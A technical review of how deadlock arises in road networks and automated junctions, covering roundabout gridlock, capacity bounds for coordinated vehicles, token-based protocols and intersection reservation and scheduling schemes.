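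FHWA reports that when traffic arrives slowly, drivers depart from the give-way rule. Entering and circulating cars start to alternate, or circulating drivers yield to entering ones. Letting in a car from the queue that is blocking an exit opens the closed route, but letting in a car from anywhere else adds to the ring without shortening that queue. If every driver always did the latter, entering traffic would have priority again.

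I have to look to simulation for the effect on a whole network.

 

Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026), in *Slower but Faster*, simulated 16 junctions 300 m apart as three-lane roundabouts and compared them with several kinds of traffic signal. Vehicles could not change their routes. On a regular grid, the roundabouts caused less delay than every signal scheme at up to three times the base demand of 1,472 vehicles an hour. On an irregular version of the grid, they did so only until demand averaged about 3.1 times the base, where traffic broke down sharply. Queues reaching from one roundabout into the next would cause such a breakdown, but the comparison used mean delay over completed trips, which cannot by itself show whether a roundabout locked up or only slowed down.

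Common capacity models do not capture the effect. They estimate how many cars can join from the gaps in the circulating stream and take the arrivals at each entry as given, so, as Dailisan and colleagues point out, they cannot represent queues that spill back from one junction into another. Many Swiss roundabouts now saturate at rush hour. Lucerne plans to replace seven of them with signals, and Ostermundigen has already replaced three.

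Engineers who keep a roundabout can meter it by putting a signal on one entry that turns red at busy times. FHWA describes metering as a cure for starvation, in which cars at another entry cannot find gaps. A detector measures the queue at the starved entry, and the signal stops cars at the entry upstream until the queue shortens. FHWA advises against planning a roundabout that will need such signals, and treats them as a remedy for unexpected demand. Main Roads Western Australia, the state's road authority, sets out criteria for installing them.

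Metering moves the queue outwards, where it needs room. Even without metering, the queue for a roundabout at the end of a motorway exit can reach back to the motorway, a problem that *Modeling Queue Lengths at Roundabouts at Freeway Ramp Terminals* calls typical of such interchanges. A pedestrian signal just beyond a roundabout also meters traffic, but it stops cars that are leaving too. Where pedestrians need a signal at a busy site, FHWA therefore suggests placing it 20 to 50 m from the yield line, so that the cars it stops have room to queue off the ring.

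FHWA's advice on railway crossings comes closest to dealing directly with a full exit. If a line crosses one arm near the roundabout, the simplest method is to close only the crossing, which works as long as the queue does not reach the ring. If the queue would reach the ring, FHWA recommends also closing most of the entries, so that cars already on the ring can leave before the train arrives.

A metering signal cannot do this selectively, because it cannot detect which entering cars are heading for the full exit. Connected automated vehicles could report their destinations, but a controller has to use that information. *The Optimal Control Algorithm of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Roundabouts* (Huang and Hou, 2025) schedules the order in which such vehicles join the ring and caps the density of traffic on it. Its constraints cover lane position, spacing, speed, acceleration, rollover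 risk and density, but not whether there is room beyond the exit. A density cap keeps entering traffic from filling the ring, but in the school example two cars on an eight-place ring were enough to lock it.

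## How many vehicles can a closed route hold before they can block one another?

In the school example, six cars deadlocked on a closed route of six places, and only two of the cars were on the roundabout. A useful limit therefore has to cover the whole closed route, including the streets beyond the exits. Bozga and Sifakis derive such a limit for every closed route in a road network. They also prove that if every closed route stays below its limit, a coordinator that follows the traffic rules can always let at least one vehicle move.

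### Free space

Their map is a graph of points joined by one-way pieces of road, each with a length and a speed limit. Pieces that cross each other belong to the same junction. Two pieces that run into one without crossing form a merge, where the incoming pieces have a fixed ranking. Each vehicle is a point on this graph with a speed and a route.

The coordinator, which Bozga and Sifakis call the Runtime, works in cycles of fixed length Δ*t*. In each cycle it gives every vehicle a free space, a length of road along the vehicle's route that starts at the vehicle's current position. The vehicle chooses its own speed within that space. At the end of the cycle the vehicle reports its new position and speed, and the coordinator computes the next free spaces.

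A safety contract divides collision avoidance between the vehicles and the coordinator. A vehicle that can stop within its free space *f* at the start of a cycle must drive a distance *δ* and end at a speed *v′* such that *δ* + *B(v′)* ≤ *f*, where *B(v′)* is its braking distance from that speed. If all vehicles have done so, and their free spaces did not overlap, the coordinator must issue new free spaces that do not overlap and are each at least as long as what the vehicle has left, *f* − *δ*. For example, a car that had 20 m and drove 8 m must be able to stop within the remaining 12 m, and its new free space must be at least 12 m long. Free spaces that enter the same junction count as overlapping. Each side's duty ensures the conditions the other relies on, so vehicles that start with separate free spaces never collide.

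A coordinator could meet this contract while every vehicle stood still forever. Bozga and Sifakis therefore add a non-blocking contract, which uses a minimum free space *fₘᵢₙ*:

- Each vehicle whose free space is at least *fₘᵢₙ* must have a speed above zero at the end of the cycle.
- If all vehicles have stopped, the coordinator must find a new free space of at least *fₘᵢₙ* for at least one of them.

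Their theorem is that some vehicle is then always moving, though strictly all of them can stop for up to one cycle. If that happens, the coordinator finds room for one vehicle, which moves in the next cycle.

The size of *fₘᵢₙ* depends on the vehicles. Bozga and Sifakis describe a speed controller that either holds a vehicle's speed or brakes or accelerates at a fixed rate. A stopped vehicle sets off if its free space covers one cycle of acceleration and the braking distance afterwards. With their illustrative values (2.5 m/s² for accelerating, 3.4 m/s² for braking, a cycle of one second), that distance is 1.25 m + 0.92 m, or about 2.2 m. Since the model treats vehicles as points, *fₘᵢₙ* must also allow for their length. A small car of just under 4 m brings the total to 6 m, the value used in the examples below.

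As printed, the vehicle's half of the contract also applies to vehicles that are already moving, and for them 2.2 m can be too little, since a car travelling at 3 m/s with 2.2 m ahead of it has to stop. This does not affect the theorem, which uses the contract only for vehicles at rest. With 6 m, the controller satisfies the contract for both stationary and moving vehicles.

### Why the traffic rules do not keep traffic moving

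Bozga and Sifakis derive the coordinator's choice of free spaces from the traffic rules. Each rule limits a vehicle's speed, and they translate that limit into a point beyond which the vehicle's free space may not extend. The rule on safe distance puts the point at the vehicle ahead, and the rule on stop signs puts it at the sign. The coordinator uses the nearest point that applies. When a free space reaches the end of a road piece, the coordinator waits until a later cycle to extend it further, so that two vehicles cannot both claim a merge. Bozga and Sifakis prove that this policy meets the safety contract. Their proof leaves out traffic lights, which need further assumptions about how the lights and the crossing vehicles behave.

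The same policy does not meet the non-blocking contract. Bozga and Sifakis give the example of a roundabout where a group of vehicles can neither advance nor leave, while all other vehicles wait to enter. The free space of each vehicle on the ring ends at the vehicle ahead, and that of each waiting vehicle ends at its entry. The rules shorten a free space only when something is already in the way, and none of them would have held a vehicle back earlier, when it could still have left room for the others. Bozga and Sifakis conclude that the coordinator has to monitor traffic on the whole map and prevent such states.

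### Critical paths

A critical path is a route along which a circle of waiting vehicles can form. Bozga and Sifakis define two kinds, one of which is a closed loop that visits each junction at most once, such as a roundabout ring or the lanes around a city block.

The other is a path that leaves a junction and returns to it, visiting every other junction at most once. It need not be a closed loop. Suppose a one-way street runs north out of a junction, bends round, and returns from the west to cross its own beginning. Cars cannot turn between the northbound and eastbound lanes where they cross, so they cannot drive round in circles, but they can still deadlock. This happens when a northbound car is stuck in the junction because the street ahead is full, and the first car in that queue, which has come all the way round, is waiting for the northbound car to clear the junction.

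To find how many vehicles can block a critical path, Bozga and Sifakis assume that one vehicle is enough to block a junction and that ⌊*ℓ* / *fₘᵢₙ*⌋ vehicles (*ℓ* / *fₘᵢₙ* rounded down) are enough to block a road piece of length *ℓ*. They do not derive the second number, but counting gaps explains it. If *k* vehicles stand on a piece, they leave *k* + 1 gaps, including those behind the last vehicle and in front of the first. All of these gaps can be shorter than *fₘᵢₙ* only if *ℓ* is less than (*k* + 1) × *fₘᵢₙ*, and the smallest *k* for which this holds is ⌊*ℓ* / *fₘᵢₙ*⌋.

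The capacity *w* of a critical path *γ* is the least number of vehicles that can block it, minus one:

*w(γ)* = *J(γ)* + Σ ⌊*ℓ(e)* / *fₘᵢₙ*⌋ − 1

Here *J(γ)* is the number of distinct junctions on the path, and the sum runs over the road pieces *e* outside junctions. Every piece must be longer than *fₘᵢₙ*, so each contributes at least one vehicle.

### A ring and a city block

For example, a single-lane roundabout might have four entries and four exits, which divide the ring into eight pieces. The four pieces from an exit to the next entry are each 8 m long, and the four from an entry to the next exit are each 12 m long. No lanes cross, so the ring has merges but no junctions in the sense of the model. If *fₘᵢₙ* is 6 m, an 8 m piece holds one vehicle and a 12 m piece holds two. Twelve vehicles can therefore block the ring, so its capacity is 11.

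The ring is 80 m round, so 12 evenly spaced vehicles would have 6.7 m each, which is more than *fₘᵢₙ*. Whether 12 can block it depends on priority at the merges. If entering vehicles have priority, a vehicle waiting at an entry can claim the road just beyond it, so the free space of the circulating vehicle behind the merge ends there. Twelve vehicles spaced 5 m from each other and from the merges are then all short of room. If circulating vehicles have priority, their free space continues past the entry to the next vehicle. It then takes 14 vehicles to bring every gap under 6 m, so the formula is cautious by two vehicles in that case.

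Suppose a route around a city block has four junctions joined by four one-way lanes, each 60 m long. Each lane holds ten vehicles and each junction holds one, so 44 vehicles can block the route and its capacity is 43. The street that crosses its own beginning has one junction. If it is also 60 m long, eleven vehicles can block it and its capacity is ten.

### The proof, and one vehicle too few

In Proposition 4, their central claim, Bozga and Sifakis prove that the policy derived from the traffic rules meets the non-blocking contract as long as every critical path holds fewer vehicles than its capacity.

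1. Suppose that all vehicles have stopped. Each one is either waiting to enter a junction that another vehicle occupies or standing behind a stopped vehicle. By the argument about wait-for graphs, some of them therefore wait in a circle.
2. This circle lies on some critical path.
3. If the path consists only of junctions, its capacity is one less than the number of junctions, so at least one junction is empty. A vehicle waiting at that junction can go. Depending on the rules, it may come from the previous junction on the path or from another entry.
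4. If the path also has road pieces and one of its junctions is empty, the same argument applies. (The printed text has "not empty" here, an evident slip.)
5. If every junction holds a vehicle, the road pieces together hold at least one vehicle fewer than the number that can block them. Some piece therefore has a gap of at least *fₘᵢₙ*, and the coordinator gives this gap to a vehicle on the piece or to one waiting to enter it.

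Each step of the proof still works if the number of vehicles equals the capacity. The capacity is already one below the number that can block the path, so the proposition's condition, "lower than the capacity", is stricter than it needs to be by one vehicle. As worded, the proposition covers up to 10 vehicles on the ring and 42 round the block, while the proof covers up to 11 and 43.

The cap also achieves more than the contract requires. The coordinator's half of the non-blocking contract applies only when all vehicles have stopped, so four deadlocked cars would not violate it if a fifth were still moving. But the argument about gaps applies to any closed circle of stopped vehicles, whatever the other traffic is doing.

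### Why a count on each route may not last

Proposition 4 guarantees that some vehicle can move at a given moment, but that move may push a route over its capacity.

Deadlock can be unavoidable even when no loop exceeds its capacity. Suppose that two one-way streets of 60 m, one to the east and one to the west, both leave from and return to the same junction, forming a figure of eight. Each loop has a capacity of ten vehicles, ten cars stand on each street, and the junction is empty. The first car on each street wants to go on to the other street. As in the proof, either can enter the junction. If the east car does, it cannot leave because the west street is full, and the first car on the west street cannot leave because the east car is in the junction. The west loop now has eleven vehicles and is deadlocked. If the west car goes first, the east loop deadlocks in the same way.

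Keeping strictly below the capacity does not solve the problem. With nine cars on each street, a car in the junction belongs to both loops, so whichever car enters first brings the other loop up to ten. A coordinator that refused every such move would hold both cars forever in front of an empty junction. It could safely allow the first move, because the west street has a free place, but it would then have to let a car out of the west street before sending another one in. The right order depends on where the cars are going, which a vehicle count does not include. A coordinator can account for destinations by checking each move separately, as OpenRing does, instead of capping the number of cars.

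Bozga and Sifakis have not tested the bound. In 2022 they were developing a simulator that applies their policies cycle by cycle, given a map and the vehicles' positions, speeds and routes. They show snapshots of two simple examples, with 5 and 18 vehicles, and report that performance scales smoothly with the number of vehicles. They do not report how full the routes were.

### A limit for the whole network

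The protocol by Cai and colleagues, in which cars coordinate among themselves without a central program, avoids the problem with the figure of eight by limiting the number of cars in the entire network. That number stays the same when cars move from one loop to another.

In this model, roads are grids of points, and cars move from point to point in discrete time steps. Among cars travelling in the same direction, those further ahead move first, and those that are level move at the same time. In each step, a car ranks its possible actions, putting safety and traffic law above progress, and chooses one. If that action conflicts with what a nearby car intends to do, as a lane change may, the car sends the other a request. The two then compare the tokens that each collected while it was making no progress, and use their identification numbers to break ties.

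A car that loses the comparison after receiving a request must take its backup action, braking as hard as it can in its own lane. A loser that has only sent requests gives up its lane change and takes the best available action straight ahead. The winner may change lanes if the move causes no collision and leaves the cars behind it enough room to brake. A car's token count returns to zero when it makes progress, so a car that keeps losing collects more tokens than the newcomers around it and eventually wins.

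The protocol prevents collisions at any density, but the proof that every car arrives requires sparse traffic, defined as *N* < *M* − 1. Here *N* is the number of cars in the whole network, and *M* is the number of grid points on the smallest loop that cars can legally drive round, not counting points in intersections.

The proof works backwards from the destinations. On a road segment where cars leave the network, the car nearest its destination reaches it, and then the next car can do the same. Segments that feed into this one then clear, because spaces keep opening ahead of them. If no chain of segments forms a loop, this argument eventually covers every segment. If a chain does form a loop, the sparsity condition guarantees an empty point on it, and the cars move up one after another, as on a roundabout with clear exits.

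One empty point on the smallest loop is enough for the argument, and *N* ≤ *M* − 1 already guarantees that. The printed condition is therefore one car stricter than necessary.

The two limits differ mostly in what they cover. If each car takes up one 6 m grid point, the city block with four 60 m lanes has *M* = 40, so the whole network may contain at most 38 cars. The formula of Bozga and Sifakis allows 43 on that block alone. Four of the five additional cars come from the junctions, because Bozga and Sifakis count one vehicle standing in each, whereas the protocol forbids cars to enter an intersection that they cannot leave before the light turns red. The fifth comes from the extra margin in the printed condition.

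A town of a hundred such blocks is still limited to 38 cars. If one of those blocks had a loop of only 20 grid points, the limit for the whole town would fall to 18. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative, because it allows for the worst possible choice of destinations, in which all the cars end up on the smallest loop.

They tested the protocol in their own simulator. Cars appeared at random at the edges of the map, received random destinations, and drove at up to three grid points per time step. No run had a deadlock or a collision, even though the runs had more cars than the condition allows. On the third map, a straight road, 77% of the cars arrived before the runs ended, about twice the share on the city-block maps. Exceeding the limit therefore does not always cause a deadlock, but the runs do not show how many cars it takes to cause one, since random destinations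 may not send many cars into the same loop at once.

### Who keeps the count

Neither proof includes a method for enforcing its limit. Cai and colleagues assume that *N* is small enough, and nothing in their protocol keeps a car from entering a network already at its limit. Bozga and Sifakis require the coordinator to keep every critical path below its capacity but do not specify which vehicles it should hold back, or where. In their closing discussion, they leave non-blocking control to future policies that account for road occupancy.

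Any such policy also has to handle many critical paths. A square of two by two city blocks has 13 loops of streets that pass no junction twice, and a square of three by three blocks has 213. If the streets are two-way, vehicles can follow each loop in either direction. The coordinator would have to check each new vehicle against every loop that contains its position, even if the vehicle is pulling out of a parking space mid-block.

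The proof of Proposition 4 covers only two reasons for a vehicle to stand still, a vehicle in the junction and a stopped vehicle ahead. Holding vehicles back adds a third. A car waiting to join a route that is at its limit may block vehicles that have to leave that route before the car can enter. To be safe, the coordinator would have to hold cars where they are not on any critical path, for example at the edge of the network. Limiting the total number of vehicles in the network has the advantage that cars have to wait for the limit only at the edge.

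### Vehicles that never get their turn

Cai and colleagues prove that every car reaches its destination, whereas Bozga and Sifakis prove only that some vehicle is always moving. That condition would hold even if one car circled a roundabout endlessly while all the others waited.

At their all-way stops, waiting time decides which vehicle goes first, and this prevents starvation. The fixed ranking at their merges does not prevent it, so vehicles on the lower-ranked road may never get in. Cai and colleagues prevent starvation by using tokens where cars compete for lanes and traffic lights at intersections. Their theorem requires traffic lights at every intersection, and each light must turn green again after a finite time.

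The two proofs cover different roads. Bozga and Sifakis's policy is proved safe at stop signs and merges but not at lights. Cai and colleagues' theorem applies only where lights control every intersection and roads have at most two lanes in each direction.

### Vehicles that are not part of the system

A single *fₘᵢₙ* has to be large enough for every vehicle on the road. If the traffic includes articulated lorries that need 18 m each, a 60 m lane holds only three, and the capacity of the city block falls from 43 to 15. The model no longer covers the roundabout, because its pieces are shorter than 18 m. Keeping *fₘᵢₙ* at 6 m and counting a lorry as three cars would give a less drastic limit, but the proof would need changing, since a lorry cannot use a 6 m gap.

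A car with a human driver breaks the assumptions of the safety contract as well as those about progress, because it does not report its position to the coordinator or keep to a free space. A parked van, like a breakdown, can close a lane even when there are far fewer vehicles than the capacity, so limiting the number of vehicles does not help. Cai and colleagues assume that the road has no obstacles, that messages always arrive and that every car follows the protocol. They list pedestrians, cyclists and imperfect sensors among the things still to be covered.

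Later versions of the two papers have not changed this. The journal version by Cai and colleagues, published in June 2023, describes the protocol as a contract between cars and also uses it to assign blame, but the protocol still guarantees progress only in sparse traffic. The abstract of Bozga and Sifakis's 2023 journal version again gives safety with respect to the traffic rules as the main result.

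In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) then removed the coordinator and let each vehicle drive using only what it can perceive nearby. They divide driving into three situations (following a road, merging and crossing) and prove that if vehicles start in a safe state and handle each situation safely, they never collide and always obey the traffic rules. The theorem does not cover whether vehicles keep moving. Before a merge or a crossing, a vehicle waits at the sign or light until the vehicle ahead of it is beyond the conflict area, much like the rule against entering a junction that one cannot leave. This keeps a queue from covering the crossing, but it does not stop the streets round a block from filling up, and no coordinator counts the vehicles on them.

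## How do automated junctions hand out turns without creating a deadlock?

Automated junctions prevent four cars from deadlocking in the middle of a crossing by granting each vehicle its whole path before it enters, so no vehicle has to stop halfway and wait for the rest of its path. Vehicles can still deadlock while queuing outside if the grants put them in an order they cannot follow. Each grant also covers only one junction, not the street beyond it.

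### Reservations

The best-known scheme is Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM), which Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone designed for a future in which all cars drive themselves. Au, Shahidi and Stone (2011), in *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management*, describe how a car and the junction's coordinator exchange messages:

1. The approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its acceleration, and the lanes by which it will enter and leave.
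2. The coordinator divides the junction into tiles and simulates the crossing, noting which tiles the car would cover at each moment.
3. If no earlier reservation covers any of those tiles at the same moment, the coordinator grants the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the car has to ask again.
4. A car may enter only with a reservation, and it must then arrive and cross as it said it would.

The original coordinator handles requests in the order they arrive, so the first car to ask for a set of tiles gets them. Au and colleagues report that in simulation this cut the delay per car by two orders of magnitude compared with traffic signals and stop signs. Later results were mixed. *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) cites studies in which reservation systems with fixed rules did worse than ordinary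 signals.

The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) distinguishes four units of reservation, including tiles. A coordinator can also reserve the whole junction for one car at a time, reserve only the points where two paths cross, or plan around the vehicles themselves, which may then use any part of the junction, including the opposing lanes. Reserving the whole junction makes a deadlock inside it impossible, but it makes cars wait even when their paths don't cross.

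### The car behind gets the slot

First-come, first-served reservations can fail when two cars share a lane. Suppose car A is at the front of the northbound lane, turning left, and car B is behind it, turning right. A southbound car has reserved a path straight across from second 10 to second 12. A requests entry at second 10, and the coordinator refuses because A's path crosses the southbound car's. B then requests entry at second 12, and the coordinator grants it. When A also requests second 12, it is refused because both cars need the same first tiles, which are now reserved for B. A has to wait for B's slot to pass, but B cannot use the slot because A is in front of it.

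The slot lapses after a few seconds, so this wait is temporary. But B still needs to cross and will request a new slot. If its request reaches the coordinator before A's next one, A has to wait again, and the first-come rule allows this to happen every time. Lu and Kim (2017), in *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory*, trace the case to Dresner and Stone's own paper and class it as a deadlock.

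One partial remedy limits how far from the junction a car may be when it requests a slot. In the version of the protocol in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), the coordinator updates a maximum reservation distance whenever it refuses a request, and lifts the limit when it grants one. If the limit is the distance at which A was last refused, B is too far back to get a slot. B might still drive inside the limit before A asks again, but once A has been refused while stopped at the line, every car behind it is beyond the limit.

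Lu and Kim's algorithm, DICA, removes the problem by ignoring any request from a car that is not at the front of its lane. A car counts as at the front if no car is ahead of it or the car ahead has begun to enter the junction. B therefore cannot hold a reservation while A is waiting for one.

DICA also delays cars where AIM would refuse them. The front car sends its size and a timed list of the positions it plans to pass through. The coordinator turns this into a sequence of rectangles, each marking the ground the car will occupy at one moment, and compares them with those of all the cars it has already confirmed. If any overlap, it moves the new car's plan later until the overlap disappears, then does the same for the next conflict. A car can always meet a later time by slowing down or, at worst, by stopping at the line. The coordinator then sends back the adjusted plan and never changes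 it.

The proof that this cannot deadlock works by adding one car at a time. With no confirmed cars, there is nothing to deadlock. If all the cars confirmed so far will get through, the next car will get through once they have gone, because its plan depends only on theirs and not on any car still waiting for confirmation. Cars wait only for cars confirmed earlier, so they cannot wait for one another in a circle. Nor can several cars block one another inside the junction, because each has a complete path to the exit before it enters.

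DICA also prevents starvation. The coordinator serves the front cars in the order they came within radio range. Only a limited number of cars fit within that range, so only a limited number can be ahead of any given car.

Both proofs assume that every vehicle is automated, measures its position exactly and follows its confirmed plan exactly, and that every message arrives correctly and on time. Lu and Kim suggest that small changes would let the algorithm cope with unreliable radio, since detectors in the road also register each car's arrival, but their proofs do not cover this. The induction also assumes that a confirmed car can leave the junction, which is not true if its exit lane is full.

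### Side roads and long waits

Reservations can also starve cars on a side road if cars on the main road always reserve the tiles they need first. Au and colleagues changed the coordinator to collect requests instead of answering each one at once. Every half second, it processes the requests for about the next three seconds as a batch, sorted by the square of the time each car has waited.

Sorting alone does not guarantee a turn, since reservations from earlier batches may already cover the tiles that the longest-waiting car needs. Au and colleagues added a lock. When a car's squared waiting time exceeds 700 (after about 26.5 seconds), the coordinator stops granting reservations to cars whose paths cross that car's path. Once the conflicting reservations already granted run out, the waiting car gets its slot. Au and colleagues proved that every vehicle eventually gets a reservation, provided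 that it asks again after each refusal. If two cars with crossing paths both pass the threshold, the lock has to favor the one that has waited longer, or each would block the other.

Au and colleagues simulated a main road crossing a side road, each with three lanes, and ran every setting 100 times for an hour. Side-road traffic was 360, 540 or 720 vehicles per hour per lane, and main-road traffic ranged from 72 to 2,200. Main-road traffic was delayed most under first come, first served, contrary to expectation. As in DICA, only the first car in each lane could request a reservation, so a single car from the side road could hold up several on the main road. Au and colleagues expect longer delays on the side road if cars further back may also request one. The first-car rule, which protects car A from car B, therefore also affects which road has to wait.

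With 540 vehicles per lane per hour on the side road and heavy traffic on the main road, the new policy cut the average delay by a factor of about 3.6. Most of the gain went to the main road, while delay on the side road rose slightly. When all roads were equally busy, the two policies performed about the same, with the batches slightly better in medium traffic and slightly worse in heavy traffic. These averages show that the guarantee adds little delay overall, but not the longest any car had to wait.

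### An order without circles

DICA avoids deadlock because its confirmations form a single sequence. A coordinator can also avoid deadlock without fixing exact times. Gregoire (2014), in *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots*, planned only the order in which vehicles pass. In a priority graph, each vehicle is a node, and an arrow from one vehicle to another means that the first passes before the second wherever their paths conflict.

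Gregoire proved that vehicles can always carry out a priority graph that has no cycles. The total-order argument applies, except that vehicles whose paths never meet need no arrow between them and can cross together. If three vehicles all have paths that conflict with one another, the three arrows can be set in eight ways. Six of these give the six possible crossing orders, and the other two are cycles.

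Whether a cycle causes a deadlock depends on the layout. Suppose three one-way roads cross in pairs and form a triangle, with one car on each road. Where their roads cross, car 1 goes before car 2, car 2 before car 3, and car 3 before car 1. If each car first reaches the crossing where it has priority, it can drive through without waiting and then, if necessary, wait before the next crossing. There is no deadlock as long as a car has room to stand between the crossings. Without that room, each car will stand on one crossing while it waits for the next, and none can move. If the cars drive in the opposite direction, each first reaches the crossing where it has to give way, and all three wait for one another however much room there is.

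Gregoire's general condition covers all these cases. An order is feasible if and only if no cycle in the graph has a set of positions at which the vehicles would violate every priority in that cycle at once. *Optimal cooperative motion planning for vehicles at intersections* (2013) shows that no cyclic order can work where three paths run through a single common point, because such a set of positions always exists there.

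He also proved that as long as the vehicles keep to a feasible order, all of them can always still get across. A vehicle may therefore brake at any moment, perhaps for a pedestrian, without causing a collision or a deadlock, though the vehicles behind it in the order wait longer. This makes a planned order more robust than a timed reservation, which a car loses or invalidates if it arrives late. But if the vehicle never moves again, those behind it are stuck, as in any breakdown.

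### Checking a schedule

A finer schedule sets the order separately for each part of the junction, which lets more cars cross at once but makes circles harder to spot. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Graph-Based Modeling, Scheduling, and Verification for Intersection Management of Intelligent Vehicles*, developed a graph for this purpose, along with formal checks that guarantee freedom from deadlock and an algorithm that builds a schedule by removing cycles. Huang (2025), in *Analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Protocol Design for Distributed Intersection Management*, a master's thesis that uses the same graph, sets out how to draw it. There is one node for each car in each zone it will pass through, and the arrows follow three rules:

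- An arrow leads from each zone on a car's path to the next zone on that path.
- If two cars come from the same lane, an arrow leads from the earlier car to the later one in every zone they share.
- If two cars from different lanes share a zone, there are two arrows between them, one in each direction, and the scheduler has to delete one.

At the crossing with four quarters, numbered anticlockwise from the south-east, a northbound car turning left passes through quarters 1, 2 and 3, and a southbound car turning left passes through 3, 4 and 1. If a scheduler treats each quarter separately, it might put the southbound car first in quarter 1 and the northbound car first in quarter 3. The arrows then run from the northbound car in 1 to the same car in 2 and 3, on to the southbound car in 3, 4 and 1, and back to the northbound car in 1. Both cars would wait at their stop lines in front of an empty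 junction. Reversing one arrow, so that the northbound car also goes first in quarter 1, breaks the circle, and the southbound car crosses after the northbound one. Reversing both, so that each car goes first in the quarter it reaches first, would be better still, because the two could then cross at the same time.

The cars can still deadlock even if this graph has no cycle. If four cars going straight on each go first in the quarter they reach first, the graph has no cycle, yet these are the four cars that deadlocked in the middle of the crossing. The arrows show only which car uses a quarter first, but a car frees its quarter only by moving into the next one. The arrow to the second car therefore has to start from the first car's next zone, or from its exit. The graph then has a cycle, because each car's move into its second quarter depends on the next car's move. Letting the northbound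 car go before the westbound one in quarter 2 fixes the schedule. The northbound car drives through, and the eastbound, southbound and westbound cars can follow.

Petri nets are another way to check for deadlock. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places under fixed rules, and each rule applies only when the required tokens are present. If the places stand for parts of a junction and the tokens for vehicles, a deadlock is a state in which vehicles remain and no rule can ever apply to them. Tsou, Lin and Jiang (2022) designed deadlock-free junction policies using nets whose tokens also carry data and times, so that the model can represent different types of vehicle.

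### Junctions without a coordinator

Cars can also work out the order among themselves, but they all have to agree on it. In Huang's scheme, the car that could reach the junction earliest goes first in every shared zone, and the cars' numbers break ties. This puts all the cars in a single order, so the schedule never has them waiting for one another in a circle. While crossing, the cars report their positions to one another ten times a second. In simulation, the system still worked with up to 55% of messages lost.

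That figure depends on what the messages contain. Huang assumes that every car knows all the others' paths and earliest arrival times at the start, so a lost message cannot make two cars compute different crossing orders. It can only delay a car in learning that a zone is free, usually until the next message. Each car keeps sending messages for two seconds after it leaves the junction, 20 in all. If 55% of messages are lost independently, the chance that another car misses all 20 is about one in 150,000.

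A single lost message can matter more when cars negotiate by asking permission. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a protocol in which a car that would normally have to give way asks every car with priority over it to let it go first. If they all agree, it crosses while they stay out. In an earlier version, each permission expired on a timer so that no car waited forever. But if the crossing car stopped in the junction, the timer could run out and let another car drive towards it.

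Casimiro and colleagues replaced the timer with a release message, which the car sends once it has left the junction. If only this message could release the junction, losing it would leave the other cars waiting for a car that had already gone. Each waiting car therefore also uses shared position data and a road map to check regularly whether the crossing car has left, and if it has, treats that as a release.

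A proof shows that the protocol remains safe even if messages are late or missing, but that cars make progress only if every message arrives within a fixed time. This is deliberate, since a car that receives no messages should wait. However, a long radio failure can therefore stop traffic at the junction even if every car follows the protocol. The simulations covered only a left turn across a priority lane. The protocol also relies on a cloud service to list the cars whose permission is needed.

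Other designs use no messages. In Katole and Sinha (2023), *A low-cost Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Intersection Management*, the first car in each lane stops in a marked area, reads the others' indicators and looks up in a table which movements are compatible. It then finds the largest group of cars that can cross together. If several groups are equally large, a fixed ranking of the lanes decides which one goes. Each of four lanes may be empty or hold a car turning left, turning right or going straight, which makes 255 combinations with at least one car. Katole and Sinha checked all of them and found no deadlock.

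The check depends on all the cars seeing the same situation. If one car misreads an indicator, it may choose a different group, and two cars may each wait for the other. The rule also takes no account of waiting time. Two cars going straight on from opposite roads always form a larger group than one car whose turn crosses both their paths, so the turning car has to wait for as long as new cars keep arriving on both roads. Katole and Sinha intend the method for quiet junctions, with up to about 500 cars an hour in each lane, where gaps in the traffic are likely.

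The algorithm of Soltani and colleagues gives higher priority to cars that need less time to reach the junction. Cars estimate each other's positions and speeds with their own sensors, and a random draw settles rare ties. Strict ordering prevents deadlock here too, provided that the cars' estimates produce the same order. In simulation, the method coped with measurement errors and caused less delay than first come, first served. Like DICA, it assumes that every vehicle is automated and follows the protocol.

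Some protocols relax the priority order to use gaps that a strict order would waste. Lu (2018), in *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic*, describes one by Reza Azimi and colleagues in which a car with lower priority may cross a shared cell first if it can clear the cell before the other car arrives. But if it has to stop in that cell, a car with higher priority must wait for one with lower priority, and the ranking no longer rules out a circle of waiting cars.

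### Several junctions in a row

All these guarantees cover a single junction and assume that a car no longer affects it after crossing. AIM and DICA take some account of traffic beyond the exit. According to Lu and Kim, AIM keeps two cars that leave by the same lane one second apart, and DICA stops the second from going faster than the first. Neither measure checks whether the lane has room for another car.

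In the city block example, each of the four lanes holds ten cars, and the first car in each lane needs to turn into the next lane round the block. If the coordinators check only the junctions themselves, they let these cars in, and each car stops in its junction and blocks the cross traffic as well. If they also check the exits, all four correctly refuse entry because every lane is full. This keeps the junctions clear for traffic going elsewhere, but the 40 cars still cannot move.

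Proving that each junction is free of deadlock does not prove that a network of them is. In a loop of four junctions, each coordinator can guarantee every car a turn only if its exit lane keeps emptying, which depends on the next junction, and the fourth depends on the first. The AGV hall, for example, deadlocked even though serving vehicles in order of arrival was sound for each crossing on its own.

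Au and colleagues worked out what else a network needs. In their model, a road network consists of positions that each hold one vehicle, with arrows to the positions a vehicle can move to next. If every position can be reached from every other, the vehicles cannot all block one another in every direction. A group of vehicles with no free position next to any of them would have to fill the whole network, including the destinations, and these empty at every step. But this is little help to a car that needs one particular street. Au and colleagues therefore proved that every vehicle with a fixed route reaches its destination if three further conditions hold:

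- Each junction eventually gives the right of way to a vehicle that keeps trying to enter a free position.
- When several vehicles compete for a position, each of them eventually wins.
- There is never a ring of vehicles in which each wants the position of the next.

Their batch policy with the lock meets the first condition, and choosing the vehicle that has waited longest meets the second. The theorem assumes the third condition but gives no way to enforce it, and their experiments used only one junction. The token protocol of Cai and colleagues avoids such rings only by limiting the number of cars in the whole network.

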